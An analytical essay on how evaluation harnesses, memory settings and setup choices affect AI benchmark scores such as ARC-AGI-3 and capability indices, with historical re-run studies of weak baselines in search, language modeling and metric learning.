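In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. The Standard harness keeps the model's past moves and visible replies, and the model has to write down anything else it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are the same two that OpenAI had switched on for Sol. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives ARC Prize's results on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

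| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Provider Adapter's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the Provider Adapter adds 35.9 to 80.5 points.

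Across reasoning effort settings, Astra's scores range from 17.5% to 62.7% in the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Part of the reason is that a score near 100% has little room to rise. But Astra also scored 34 points higher with effort set to "none" in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. A likely explanation is that Astra lacks its earlier reasoning in the Standard harness and has to spend much of its effort working things out again. The costs fit this explanation. Provider Adapter runs cost $17,332 to $23,457 each, while Standard runs cost $26,098 to $49,791. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter.

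In the Standard column, Astra oddly did twice as well with no reasoning effort as with low effort. With private reasoning switched off, it may have worked things out in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and its policy is to run each test only once, so chance may have played a part.

ARC Prize replied to the dispute by saying that the two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize decided to publish and label both scores from then on.

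This is a sensible policy, but the Standard harness differs from the human test more than the comparison to a visitor at the testing center suggests. A person playing the game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The Standard harness removes that memory, so the model has to take notes to compensate. Taking notes is a useful skill, and Astra was good at it, inventing a shorthand in which "retract10 to2" was one step of a planned sequence. But a model can get a low Standard score because it solves puzzles badly, takes poor notes, or both.

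Readers can still easily mix up the two kinds of score. ARC Prize's *Results* page has a single column for ARC-AGI-3 and doesn't name the harness. It lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. Further down, it lists GPT-6's 99.95% and Sol's 7.78% as if they were comparable.

The Standard scores are comparable over time only if the Standard harness stayed the same, but its prompt changed during the year. At launch, the prompt told the model that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn. By September 21, it also invited the model to include any context it wanted to carry forward, as Lencevicius (2026) notes in *When the harness decides success*. This wording may have helped later models if ARC Prize added it after testing Sol in July. The rule for dropping old messages, including its limit of 175,000 characters, was the same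 in July and September. In October, ARC Prize removed a limit on the length of summaries, but the Standard harness doesn't write summaries.

### Which part of the memory mattered

OpenAI switched on both settings and reported only their combined effect. Lencevicius tried to separate their effects, starting with an artificial task. A small OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna, saw a fact early and needed it later to choose among ten options. With the full history, the model chose correctly in all 200 episodes. When the harness dropped old turns, the model chose correctly in only 15, close to chance. But when another version of the task let the model look the fact up again, it did so and chose correctly in all 200, even with old turns missing.

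Losing history does the most harm when the model can't easily recover the information. An ARC-AGI-3 player learns the rules by trying things, and the current board may not show those rules, so a model that has lost one must take more actions to find it again.

Lencevicius then ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the public games, changing the harness step by step from Standard to Provider Adapter.

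| Version of the harness | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Standard: drops old turns, invites notes | 9.2 |
| Summarizes old turns, invites notes | 63.1 |
| Summarizes old turns, no invitation | 36.3 |
| Provider Adapter: summarizes old turns, returns the model's earlier reasoning, no invitation | 71.8 |

Summaries and notes together closed 86% of the gap, without restoring any of the model's private reasoning. Any company's model can write a summary, so ARC Prize could give its common harness a better memory and still use the same interface for everyone.

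The experiment is too small to establish the exact shares. Only one run counts for each version and game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58.2 and 18.1. The last step, which adds the earlier reasoning, accounts for 57% of the gap, but only 35% if a different run of one game counts. Lencevicius also picked games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help.

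ARC Prize's own runs of this model on all 25 public games fit the same explanation. Of the first two levels in each game, the model finished 39 of the 47 it reached in the Standard harness and 47 of 50 in the Provider Adapter. From level 4 on, it finished 15 of 26 and 63 of 75, respectively, so the difference was larger later in the game, when there was more to remember. But each run stops at the first level the model can't finish, so these rates add little information beyond how far each run got.

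### When a harness supplies the solution

This view sets no limits if every setup that raises a score counts as suiting the model. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, so the model contributes nothing to the score. Retained reasoning is at the other extreme, because it gives the model only what the model itself produced. Most ARC-AGI-3 harnesses fall between these two.

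Fox and colleagues' harness, PRO-LONG, is one of the hard cases. It adds only a log of every board and action to an ordinary coding agent, and the model can search the log by writing code. The prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't tell the model to build a simulator of the game. On the public games, GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% as a coding agent without the log and 41.2% with it. It had scored 0.43% in the official harness, but on the semi-private games and with a different limit on actions.

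Fox and colleagues also added GPT-5.5's tools one at a time. It scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% when it could also search the text, 38.3% when it could run Python, and 41.2% when it could write and edit files. In a maze game where the player moves two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 used these tools to write a simulator and search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log.

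In that maze, the harness supplied a perfect record and a computer to run programs on, and the model wrote the programs. Two further results suggest that PRO-LONG doesn't contain the solution. First, the score still depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5 reached 60.1% with the best of five attempts at each game, while Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 82.1% with the best of only two attempts. A harness that contained the answers would lift both models to the same level. Second, the log also helps with NetHack, a much older dungeon game with different rules, where the average best score over five episodes rose from 13.5% to 24.5% with GPT-5.6. Advice that worked only on ARC-AGI-3 would not have helped there.

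ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG as well. For a maze with guards and patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to model the patrols. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people in its tests had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That is the right reading for a comparison with people, but the distinction matters less to somebody deciding whether to give Astra a task, since coding products come with an interpreter.

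OpenAI's argument would justify more than the two memory settings OpenAI switched on. If a test should match the way people use a model, a model that many people use inside Codex should be able to run code during the test. Chollet's rule, that a setting should be general-purpose and open to everyone, would arguably allow a plain code interpreter too. ARC Prize keeps code execution off by default because it wants to measure how a model performs without outside help.

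Fox and colleagues describe three other harnesses that contain more of their designers' thinking. WorldModeler has a prompt of about 600 lines that instructs the model to write a simulator of the game and keep it up to date. Schema supplies twelve custom tools, including one that checks such a simulator against past moves. Arcgentica, from the company Symbolica, divides the work among four helpers called Explorer, Theorist, Tester and Solver. In each harness, a person has worked out how to approach an unfamiliar game, and the model carries out the method. Symbolica's developers denied that their harness was specific to the benchmark, but Chollet called it "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" in a reply to lairv in the online discussion *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*.

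Once a model had a full record and could run code, extra guidance on how to tackle the games seems to have added about four points at most. Fox and colleagues compared the harnesses on the public games with a limit of 500 actions per game. With GPT-5.5, WorldModeler scored 45.1% and PRO-LONG 41.2%. With Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Arcgentica scored 39.0% and PRO-LONG 42.4%. Schema reached 84.4% by taking the better of two attempts with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.8, while PRO-LONG reached 82.1% with two attempts by Fable 5. Fox and colleagues were testing their own harness against its rivals, and scores vary considerably from run to run.

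However, all these harness builders could study the 25 public games, and ARC Prize worries that a harness can fit those games without helping on others. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize describes hiring researchers to build harnesses with three public games to study, then testing the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of one game, TR87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%. In another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that the success of such harnesses doesn't carry over to games their builders haven't seen.

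The example doesn't support that conclusion well. TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers were targeting, so the 97.1% looks like a success on an unfamiliar game. The failure on BP35 shows that the harness doesn't help everywhere, but that could be because BP35 is harder.

The worry is reasonable, and the most striking harness scores don't resolve it because they come from the public games. A forum post by westurner quotes Schema's makers as reporting 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even higher score for Opus 5 and compares it with the model's official 30.16%, which comes from the semi-private games. The post presents the harness as the one developers use in production every day, but the code it includes creates the model's tools with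 a function named after PRO-LONG. Running these harnesses on the semi-private games would show how much of their success depends on prior exposure to the public ones.

### What Astra's two scores show about the model

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW, a technology news site, admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made this comparison too, and points out that the scores come from different harnesses. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol.

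That rise of 54.9 points comes close to meeting the strict view's main requirement. Both models played the same games in a harness that discarded their reasoning, although an invitation to take notes may have been added to the prompt between the two tests. The rise suggests that Astra is far better than Sol at playing these games when its reasoning is discarded, but it doesn't show why. Astra may be better at working out rules, at taking notes or at both, and OpenAI may have trained it on similar games. According to a comment in intenex's forum thread, Chollet had expected a leading model to max out the test "in about a year, though it depends on how much it gets explicitly targeted". Astra took about six months. When Opus 5's score jumped in July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* named targeted training as a plausible factor. Gains from such training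 belong to the model, because they are in its weights, but they may not carry over to other kinds of problem.

The 99.9% score shows that Astra can solve nearly all of these games when it keeps its own reasoning. At maximum effort, it also used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels. The 62.7% score was therefore far below the limit of its ability. But the 99.9% can't show how much OpenAI's models had improved since July, because ARC Prize's results give no Provider Adapter score for Sol.

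On the public games, OpenAI's two settings multiplied Sol's score by almost 2.9. If they did the same on the semi-private games, Sol's score there would rise from 7.8% to roughly 22%. Astra at maximum effort scores 98.6%, which is 90.8 points above Sol's 7.8%. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 55 of those points and the harness for 36. If we change the harness first, the harness accounts for about 15 and the model for 76. The split depends on the order, as it did for Gemini and GPT-4, but here the newer model is far ahead in both harnesses.

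Astra already scores close to 100% on these games with the Provider Adapter, so that setup can measure little further progress. Astra's best Standard score is 62.7%, which leaves later models much more room to improve.

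## Third view: the long trend can be trusted even when single comparisons cannot

On the third view, disputes like the one over Astra and Sol matter much less when we look at hundreds of scores from several years instead of comparing two models. Each score contains some error from its setup, but a weak harness lowers some scores and allowing many attempts raises others, so the errors partly cancel across many models and tests.

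Suppose setup choices typically move a score by 4 points, up or down, independently on each test. The average over 20 tests will then typically be off by only about 0.9 points (4 divided by the square root of 20).

The total gain over a long trend is also large compared with the errors. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast the best models were improving and converted the result into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, such as 50%. The paper's formula implies growth of about 7.6-fold a year, or roughly 440-fold in three years, which is almost nine doublings. If one of those doublings came from a better harness rather than from the models, the doubling time would be 4.6 months instead of 4.1.

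The same mistake distorts a short trend far more. At that rate, the time horizon doubles about one and a half times in six months, so removing one false doubling would leave only half a doubling, a third of the measured growth. The argument therefore supports long trends much better than it supports claims that progress has recently sped up.

### Rankings that hold when scores don't

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on benchmarks, makes a related argument about rankings. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he called benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He explains the phrase in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put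 theirs online and competed over the same questions for years. The field kept finding better models with these tests, even though this practice should have ruined them.

Hardt's main evidence comes from image recognition. Models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but made up of noisy material from the web. When they trained the main architectures of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. But accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are reliable for ranking models but not for measuring them.

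The ImageNot researchers trained every architecture on the same data, whereas today's language model developers use different data. Hardt accepts that this weakens his case when it is applied to language models, since a worse model may score higher because it "crammed better for the test". He suggests training every model on the same task-specific data just before the test. He also warns that benchmarks combining many tasks into one ranking work like elections, so adding weak models can change the order at the top. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

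Even a perfectly stable ranking can't show how fast models are improving. It can show that this year's best model beats last year's, but not whether the gap between them is larger than the previous year's gap. Comparing the gaps requires tests with a common scale.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known scale of this kind is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI built on Ho, Denain and colleagues' method. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a test:

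expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and a is the test's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
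|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in ability raises the score by 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other, so a jump in a raw score means little until we know how steeply scores on that test rise with ability.

Epoch AI estimates the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by looking for values that fit the observed scores. Scores from models that took several tests show how the difficulties of those tests compare. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 0.1. Model A scores 50% on the first and 27% on the second, so the second must be 10 points harder. Model B takes only the second test and scores 50%. B's ability is therefore 10 points above A's, and the formula predicts that B would score 73% on the first test.

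This linking also spreads setup errors from one model to another. If A scored 27% on the second test only because of a poor harness, and would have scored 50% with a good one, then the two tests are equally hard and B's 10-point lead over A is false. With many models and tests, one bad score has much less influence. Epoch AI also includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

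The formula doesn't use release dates, so the higher scores of newer models are not built into it. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

The scores in the index still reflect differences in setup. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions, but Ho, Denain and colleagues note that scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses. When a model has several scores on one test, the index uses the highest, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities. Epoch AI lists like-for-like scores among the improvements it still wants to make.

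### Independent measurements that agree

If setup errors dominated the ECI, an index built from other benchmarks should give different results. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with its own measure, built from different benchmarks. The two had a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Among the 93 versions used for a closer comparison, the best models improved at similar rates, by 1.16 standard deviations a year on the ECI and 1.24 on the paper's measure.

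Time horizons provide a different kind of check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates them by giving models more than a hundred software tasks and timing human experts on most of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues used their index to predict METR's time horizons, and it accounted for 85% of the variation (on a logarithmic scale). The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%, so the combined index predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark.

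The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures time horizons on cybersecurity tasks. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the task length at which the best models succeed 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results for the same period.

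The agreement is more convincing because the two organizations set up their tests differently. AISI runs every model in a simple harness with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, much as proponents of the strict view recommend. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes choosing a harness for each model, which can be the developer's own, and adjusting it on a small set of practice tasks. If either policy badly distorted the trend, we would expect the doubling times to differ more, unless differences between the tasks happened to hide the distortion.

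The two measurements are not fully independent, though, because METR's tasks include some cybersecurity and the organizations test many of the same models. The close match is also new, since AISI's estimate was still 8 months in November 2025.

When AISI left out one model at a time, its estimate of the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single faulty run produced the trend. But this check can't detect an error that grows from one release to the next, because the growing error is still present in the other models' results.

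### Errors that grow with time

The third view holds only if setup errors don't grow steadily over the years. If setups made every model's index score 5 points too high, the trend would still have the right slope. But if better setups add another 3 points each year, a measured rise of 14 points a year includes only 11 points of improvement in the models. Averaging over more tests won't correct this if the same drift affects them all.

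Harnesses improve and token budgets grow over time, and both push scores upward. Harness builders keep the changes that raise scores, and testers have little reason to rerun old models in the new harnesses. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks and expects that even more would help, especially with recent models. When budgets rise, the newest models therefore gain both from having more tokens and from using them better.

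Tuning for well-known tests has a similar effect. Developers can choose training data with these tests in mind, and test questions may leak into that data by accident. The resulting gains exaggerate a model's general ability. New tests reduce the problem until they become well known too. The ECI uses each model's highest score, which may add to the drift because newer models often have more settings to try.

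*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the biases in benchmarks may not cancel, and that 20 benchmarks with the same trend may amount to "something like 3 data points". In the earlier example with 4-point errors, a correlation of only 0.3 between the errors on different tests is enough to make 20 tests as informative as about three independent ones. The average is then typically off by 2.3 points instead of 0.9, and adding more tests cannot bring that error below about 2.2.

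Some errors understate progress. AISI's fixed token limit understates what the newest models can do, and a test that has become too easy hides their lead over older ones. These errors may not cancel out the ones that overstate progress, and the balance can shift whenever testers change a budget or a set of tasks.

Someone who wants to know how fast complete AI systems, including their harnesses, are improving can treat the part of the drift that comes from better harnesses as real progress.

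### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic used its own version of the index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to judge whether progress had sped up with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic took each model's best-scoring configuration, kept only the models that set a new high, and fitted two straight lines to their scores over time. It then divided the slope of the later line by that of the earlier one.

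The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the first line ended and the second began. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind those figures. Growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is at Opus 4.6, which was released two months before Mythos Preview. The 67.4 slope depends almost entirely on a single new model.

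Anthropic acknowledged that few of its benchmarks were hard enough to place Mythos Preview precisely, and that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the jump look larger or smaller. The method also raises false alarms easily. When Ho, Denain and colleagues tried a similar test on simulated data with no acceleration, it wrongly found acceleration 38% of the time on average.

Outsiders disagreed about what the jump meant. In Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Mythos Preview shows about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index but is roughly on trend on Epoch AI's public index. Todd's best guess was that the results differ because Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks. But Epoch AI had not published a score for the model, and a reader pointed out under the post that the "public" figure was converted from Anthropic's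 own data, so it was not a second measurement. Forecasting AI Futures also noted that the conversion gave an older model, Claude 3 Opus, a score that didn't match its published one.

Anthropic published the scores only as a plot, which made them harder to check than they should have been. AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* relies on values that a statistician extracted from the image. Todd adds that Anthropic fixed the wrong release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which made its later scores too high. That would distort a comparison with other companies' models, but not the ratio of the two slopes, since rescaling the index multiplies both by the same amount.

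Todd used Anthropic's index to predict a 50% time horizon of about 40 hours for Mythos Preview, and Forecasting AI Futures used it to predict 87 hours. METR's tasks could not show which prediction was closer, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours.

The evidence for a jump was better in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI also found it well above trend, but Epoch AI's index includes some of AISI's tests, so the two findings are not fully independent. Part of the public argument came from confusion over the name Mythos Preview, which covered two versions that testers had used. The earlier version was close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the one Anthropic released to partners was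 much stronger.

Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's old trend, and Forecasting AI Futures thought Mythos Preview's jump was probably an outlier. Later data made that less likely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that in November 2026 METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate covers about a year of progress, so it depends less on any single model, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

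The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its acceleration is a measurement error that shrank over time. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Rerunning Anthropic's older models in today's setups would test the first explanation. Outsiders can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

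## Whether older machine-learning gains survived re-running

Researchers can also check individual gains against long-term trends. If dozens of papers report improvements on the same tests, the best scores on those tests should rise over the years. In *Improvements that don't add up*, Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009) applied this check to search engines and found little evidence of a rise. Other researchers later re-ran well-known methods for modeling language and comparing images, which can show where a reported gain came from.

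### A decade of search papers

Search researchers share test collections made up of documents, queries and human judgments of which documents are relevant. Many come from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations to which research groups submit their systems. The usual score is average precision. For each relevant document in the ranked results, the tester works out what share of the results down to that point is relevant, then averages those shares. If a query has two relevant documents and the system ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A system's overall score is the mean over all queries.

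In *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, a companion paper, Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues tabulated results from 108 papers published at two leading conferences between 1998 and 2008. Scores on the standard document-search task showed no upward trend. Terrier, a free search system released in 2005, scored 0.248 on one popular collection, higher than all but four of the results later published on that collection. Few readers could have noticed the lack of improvement, because the papers used 83 different test collections, many of them made by splitting or combining the same 11.

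Armstrong, Moffat and Webber also re-ran older technology. TREC's queries and documents change from year to year, so a higher winning score may only mean that the test got easier. To account for this, they ran five public search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005, and used the results to judge how good each year's original entries had been. Neither the typical entries nor the best ones had improved overall.

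Dozens of accurately measured gains can add up to no progress if the baselines are weak. Suppose one method adds synonyms to the query, another adds them to the documents, and each raises the score of a system with neither from 0.20 to 0.23. Both papers correctly report a gain of 0.03. But the two methods solve the same problem, so adding one to a system that already has the other may gain almost nothing, leaving the best score near 0.23.

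In *Examining Additivity and Weak Baselines* (2016), Kharazmi, Scholer and colleagues tested how often this happens with newer methods. In one experiment, they applied six methods for diversifying search results to 71 systems that research groups had submitted to TREC. A method's significant gain over a weak system poorly predicted its effect on a strong one, and some methods made strong systems worse.

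However, Kharazmi and colleagues also found a fault in the 2009 survey. Its best-known charts mix results from short queries of a few keywords with results from longer queries that fully describe what the user wants. The best original TREC score, marked by a line, usually came from the long queries. When Kharazmi and colleagues kept only the short queries, published systems had beaten the best original score more than once on every collection they re-plotted, and most systems had beaten it on two collections. Terrier's 0.248 has a similar problem, since it came from queries that included a one-sentence description. The survey remains good evidence that baselines were weak, but it is weaker evidence that search had stopped improving. The survey itself found that scores kept rising on one task, picking out the key web pages on a topic.

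### Old language models, newly tuned

Melis, Dyer and Blunsom at DeepMind re-ran and compared three networks that predict the next word of a text in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017). The oldest was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. The recurrent highway network (RHN) was a recent human design, and the NAS (neural architecture search) network came from an automated search through thousands of candidates.

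The measure is perplexity. If a model gives the correct words in a text of N words the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N)

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 60 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 60 equally likely words.

Melis and colleagues gave each network the same parameter budget and used an automated tuner to search for the best training settings, which took about 1,500 trials for one version of the LSTM. These are the results for networks with about 24 million parameters on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

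| Network | Earlier published perplexity | Perplexity after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (published 2014) | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

The RHN led the LSTM by 13 points in the published figures but trailed it by 3.9 after tuning. Retraining a network from a different random start changed its score by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treat a gap of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The 13-point gap overstates the RHN's original advantage, because another group had already brought a slightly larger LSTM down to 69.0.

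Much of the LSTM's improvement came from two training techniques that the published RHN had used and the 2014 LSTM had not. One is sharing a table of word representations between the network's input and output. The other is a form of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training so that it memorizes less. When Melis and colleagues removed the shared table from their best LSTM, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2. Without the dropout, it rose to 64.5. Anyone who credited the RHN's design for its advantage over the 2014 LSTM was also crediting it for gains from these techniques.

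Tuning mattered just as much on Wikitext-2, which is about twice as large as the Penn Treebank. An LSTM with settings tuned for the Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on Wikitext-2, and one tuned on Wikitext-2 itself scored 65.9. That 10.4-point difference is larger than the 9.7-point difference between the best LSTM and the RHN on the same text.

On a third dataset, where the networks predict single characters, the LSTM only tied the RHN, and the RHN's published score remained better than either. Melis and colleagues had trained their networks for only about a tenth as long, however. They concede that their setup might favor LSTMs, but think it more likely that the RHN's inventors had already tuned it well, which left less to gain. A separate team working at the same time reached 57.3 with an LSTM, so the strong LSTM result doesn't depend on one laboratory's code.

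Language modeling had still improved. A perplexity of 58.3 is far better than 78.4, and the techniques behind the improvement were mostly new. But the re-run contradicted the explanation that the new network designs had produced it.

### Image similarity and the wrong network

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a shop can find the products that look most like a customer's photo. Researchers most often redesign the loss function, the formula that penalizes the network during training. The classic contrastive loss, from 2006, penalizes it when two images of the same class are far apart or two images of different classes are too close. By 2019, many papers were reporting that their new losses had more than doubled the accuracy achieved with contrastive loss.

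Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that metric-learning papers had often changed the underlying network as well as the method. The field usually starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, and some of these networks perform better than others before metric learning begins. On CUB200, a set of bird photos, the nearest match without metric learning is of the right class 41.1% of the time with GoogleNet and 48.7% with ResNet50, a difference of 7.6 points. On Cars196, a set of car photos, ResNet50 leads by 9.6 points. A widely cited 2017 paper compared its ResNet50 results with those of methods that used GoogleNet, and attributed the large gain to its own method.

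Smaller changes also went uncredited. Some papers described a simple way of cropping the training images, but their code used a better one. A 2019 paper didn't mention that its code froze some of the network's internal settings during training, which added two points on CUB200, according to a comment in the code.

Most papers also had no validation set, the separate data normally used for tuning. Researchers measured accuracy on the test images at intervals during training and reported the highest figure. The highest of many scores is partly luck, so it tends to overstate accuracy, and choosing settings by their test scores adds to this bias.

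The baseline scores for the old losses were poor. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of them to a 2016 paper whose code used only half as many image pairs as images in each batch, or 16 of the 496 possible pairs in a batch of 32. The code also set an important constant in the triplet loss, another classic, to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Later papers mostly copied the low scores instead of running the old losses themselves.

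For their own comparison, Musgrave and colleagues trained the same network with each loss function, using the same image cropping. They tuned each loss on held-out parts of the training data, used the test images only at the end, and averaged ten runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest match was correct.

| Dataset | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best newer loss |
|---|---|---|
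| CUB200 (birds) | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars196 (cars) | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Stanford Online Products | 73.1 | 76.2 |

In the re-runs, the claimed doubling disappeared on the bird dataset and shrank to relative gains of 4 to 5% on the car and product datasets. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend since 2006 as roughly flat. That is fair compared with the original claims, but the remaining gains on cars and products are several times larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The best-performing losses on those two datasets, CosFace and ArcFace, came from face recognition, and metric learning papers had consistently left such losses out of their comparisons.

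Equal conditions also put one method at a disadvantage. A loss called FastAP came last or close to last on all three datasets when the networks trained on 32 images at a time, but it did about as well as the others in a further test on the bird dataset with 256 at a time. Re-running every method with the same setup can therefore make one look worse than it is, just as a shared harness can make a model look worse than it is.

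### Neural search: a charge and its withdrawal

In December 2018 Jimmy Lin, a search researcher at the University of Waterloo, renewed Armstrong's complaint, this time against neural networks. His paper *The Neural Hype and Comparisons Against Weak Baselines* compared the scores from two recent papers with those of a carefully tuned older method. That method ranks documents by the query words they contain, adds words from the top results to the query, and searches again. The two papers, which Lin did not name, had both used Robust04, a collection of news articles with 249 judged queries.

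The neural system in one paper had an average precision of 0.2971, and the old method scored 0.2973. The other paper's best system scored 0.272 against 0.2991, though Lin noted that its main experiments used a different collection. He suspected that researchers tune their baselines less carefully than their own methods because a better baseline reduces the improvement they can report. He said that two hand-picked papers could not represent the whole field, and he left out systems trained on records of user clicks.

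A larger study followed within months, but it was not independent because Lin co-wrote it. In *Critically Examining the "Neural Hype"*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2019) searched eleven journals and conferences for every paper with results on Robust04 and extracted scores from 109. A third of the papers used a baseline below the median system from the original 2004 evaluation. Only six papers beat the best system from that evaluation, and the highest score, 0.3686, was from 2009 and did not involve a neural network.

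Yang and colleagues then added five neural models to the tuned older method, which scored 0.3033 by itself. Four made no significant difference. The fifth, DRMM, raised the score to 0.3152. This gain was about half the 0.024 that DRMM's inventors had reported over a weaker baseline, although the two experiments used different code.

In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model that learns from a large amount of ordinary text and then needs only a little further training for a particular task. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (Lin, Nogueira and Yates, 2020) reports how scores then rose on a public leaderboard for finding passages that answer real web queries. For each query, a system gets 1 point if the first relevant passage is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to tenth place. On January 2, 2019, the best score, averaged over all queries, was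 0.281. On January 7, a system using BERT scored 0.359. Within weeks, at least two other teams confirmed that BERT worked well on this task.

BERT also passed the test that Lin had set for neural search. Birch, a BERT system he helped build, scored 0.3697 on Robust04, barely above the 2009 record. But that record came from a combination of several systems, whereas Birch used a single neural model on top of keyword search. Birch also beat the tuned older method in Yang and colleagues' study by about 0.066, more than five times DRMM's gain.

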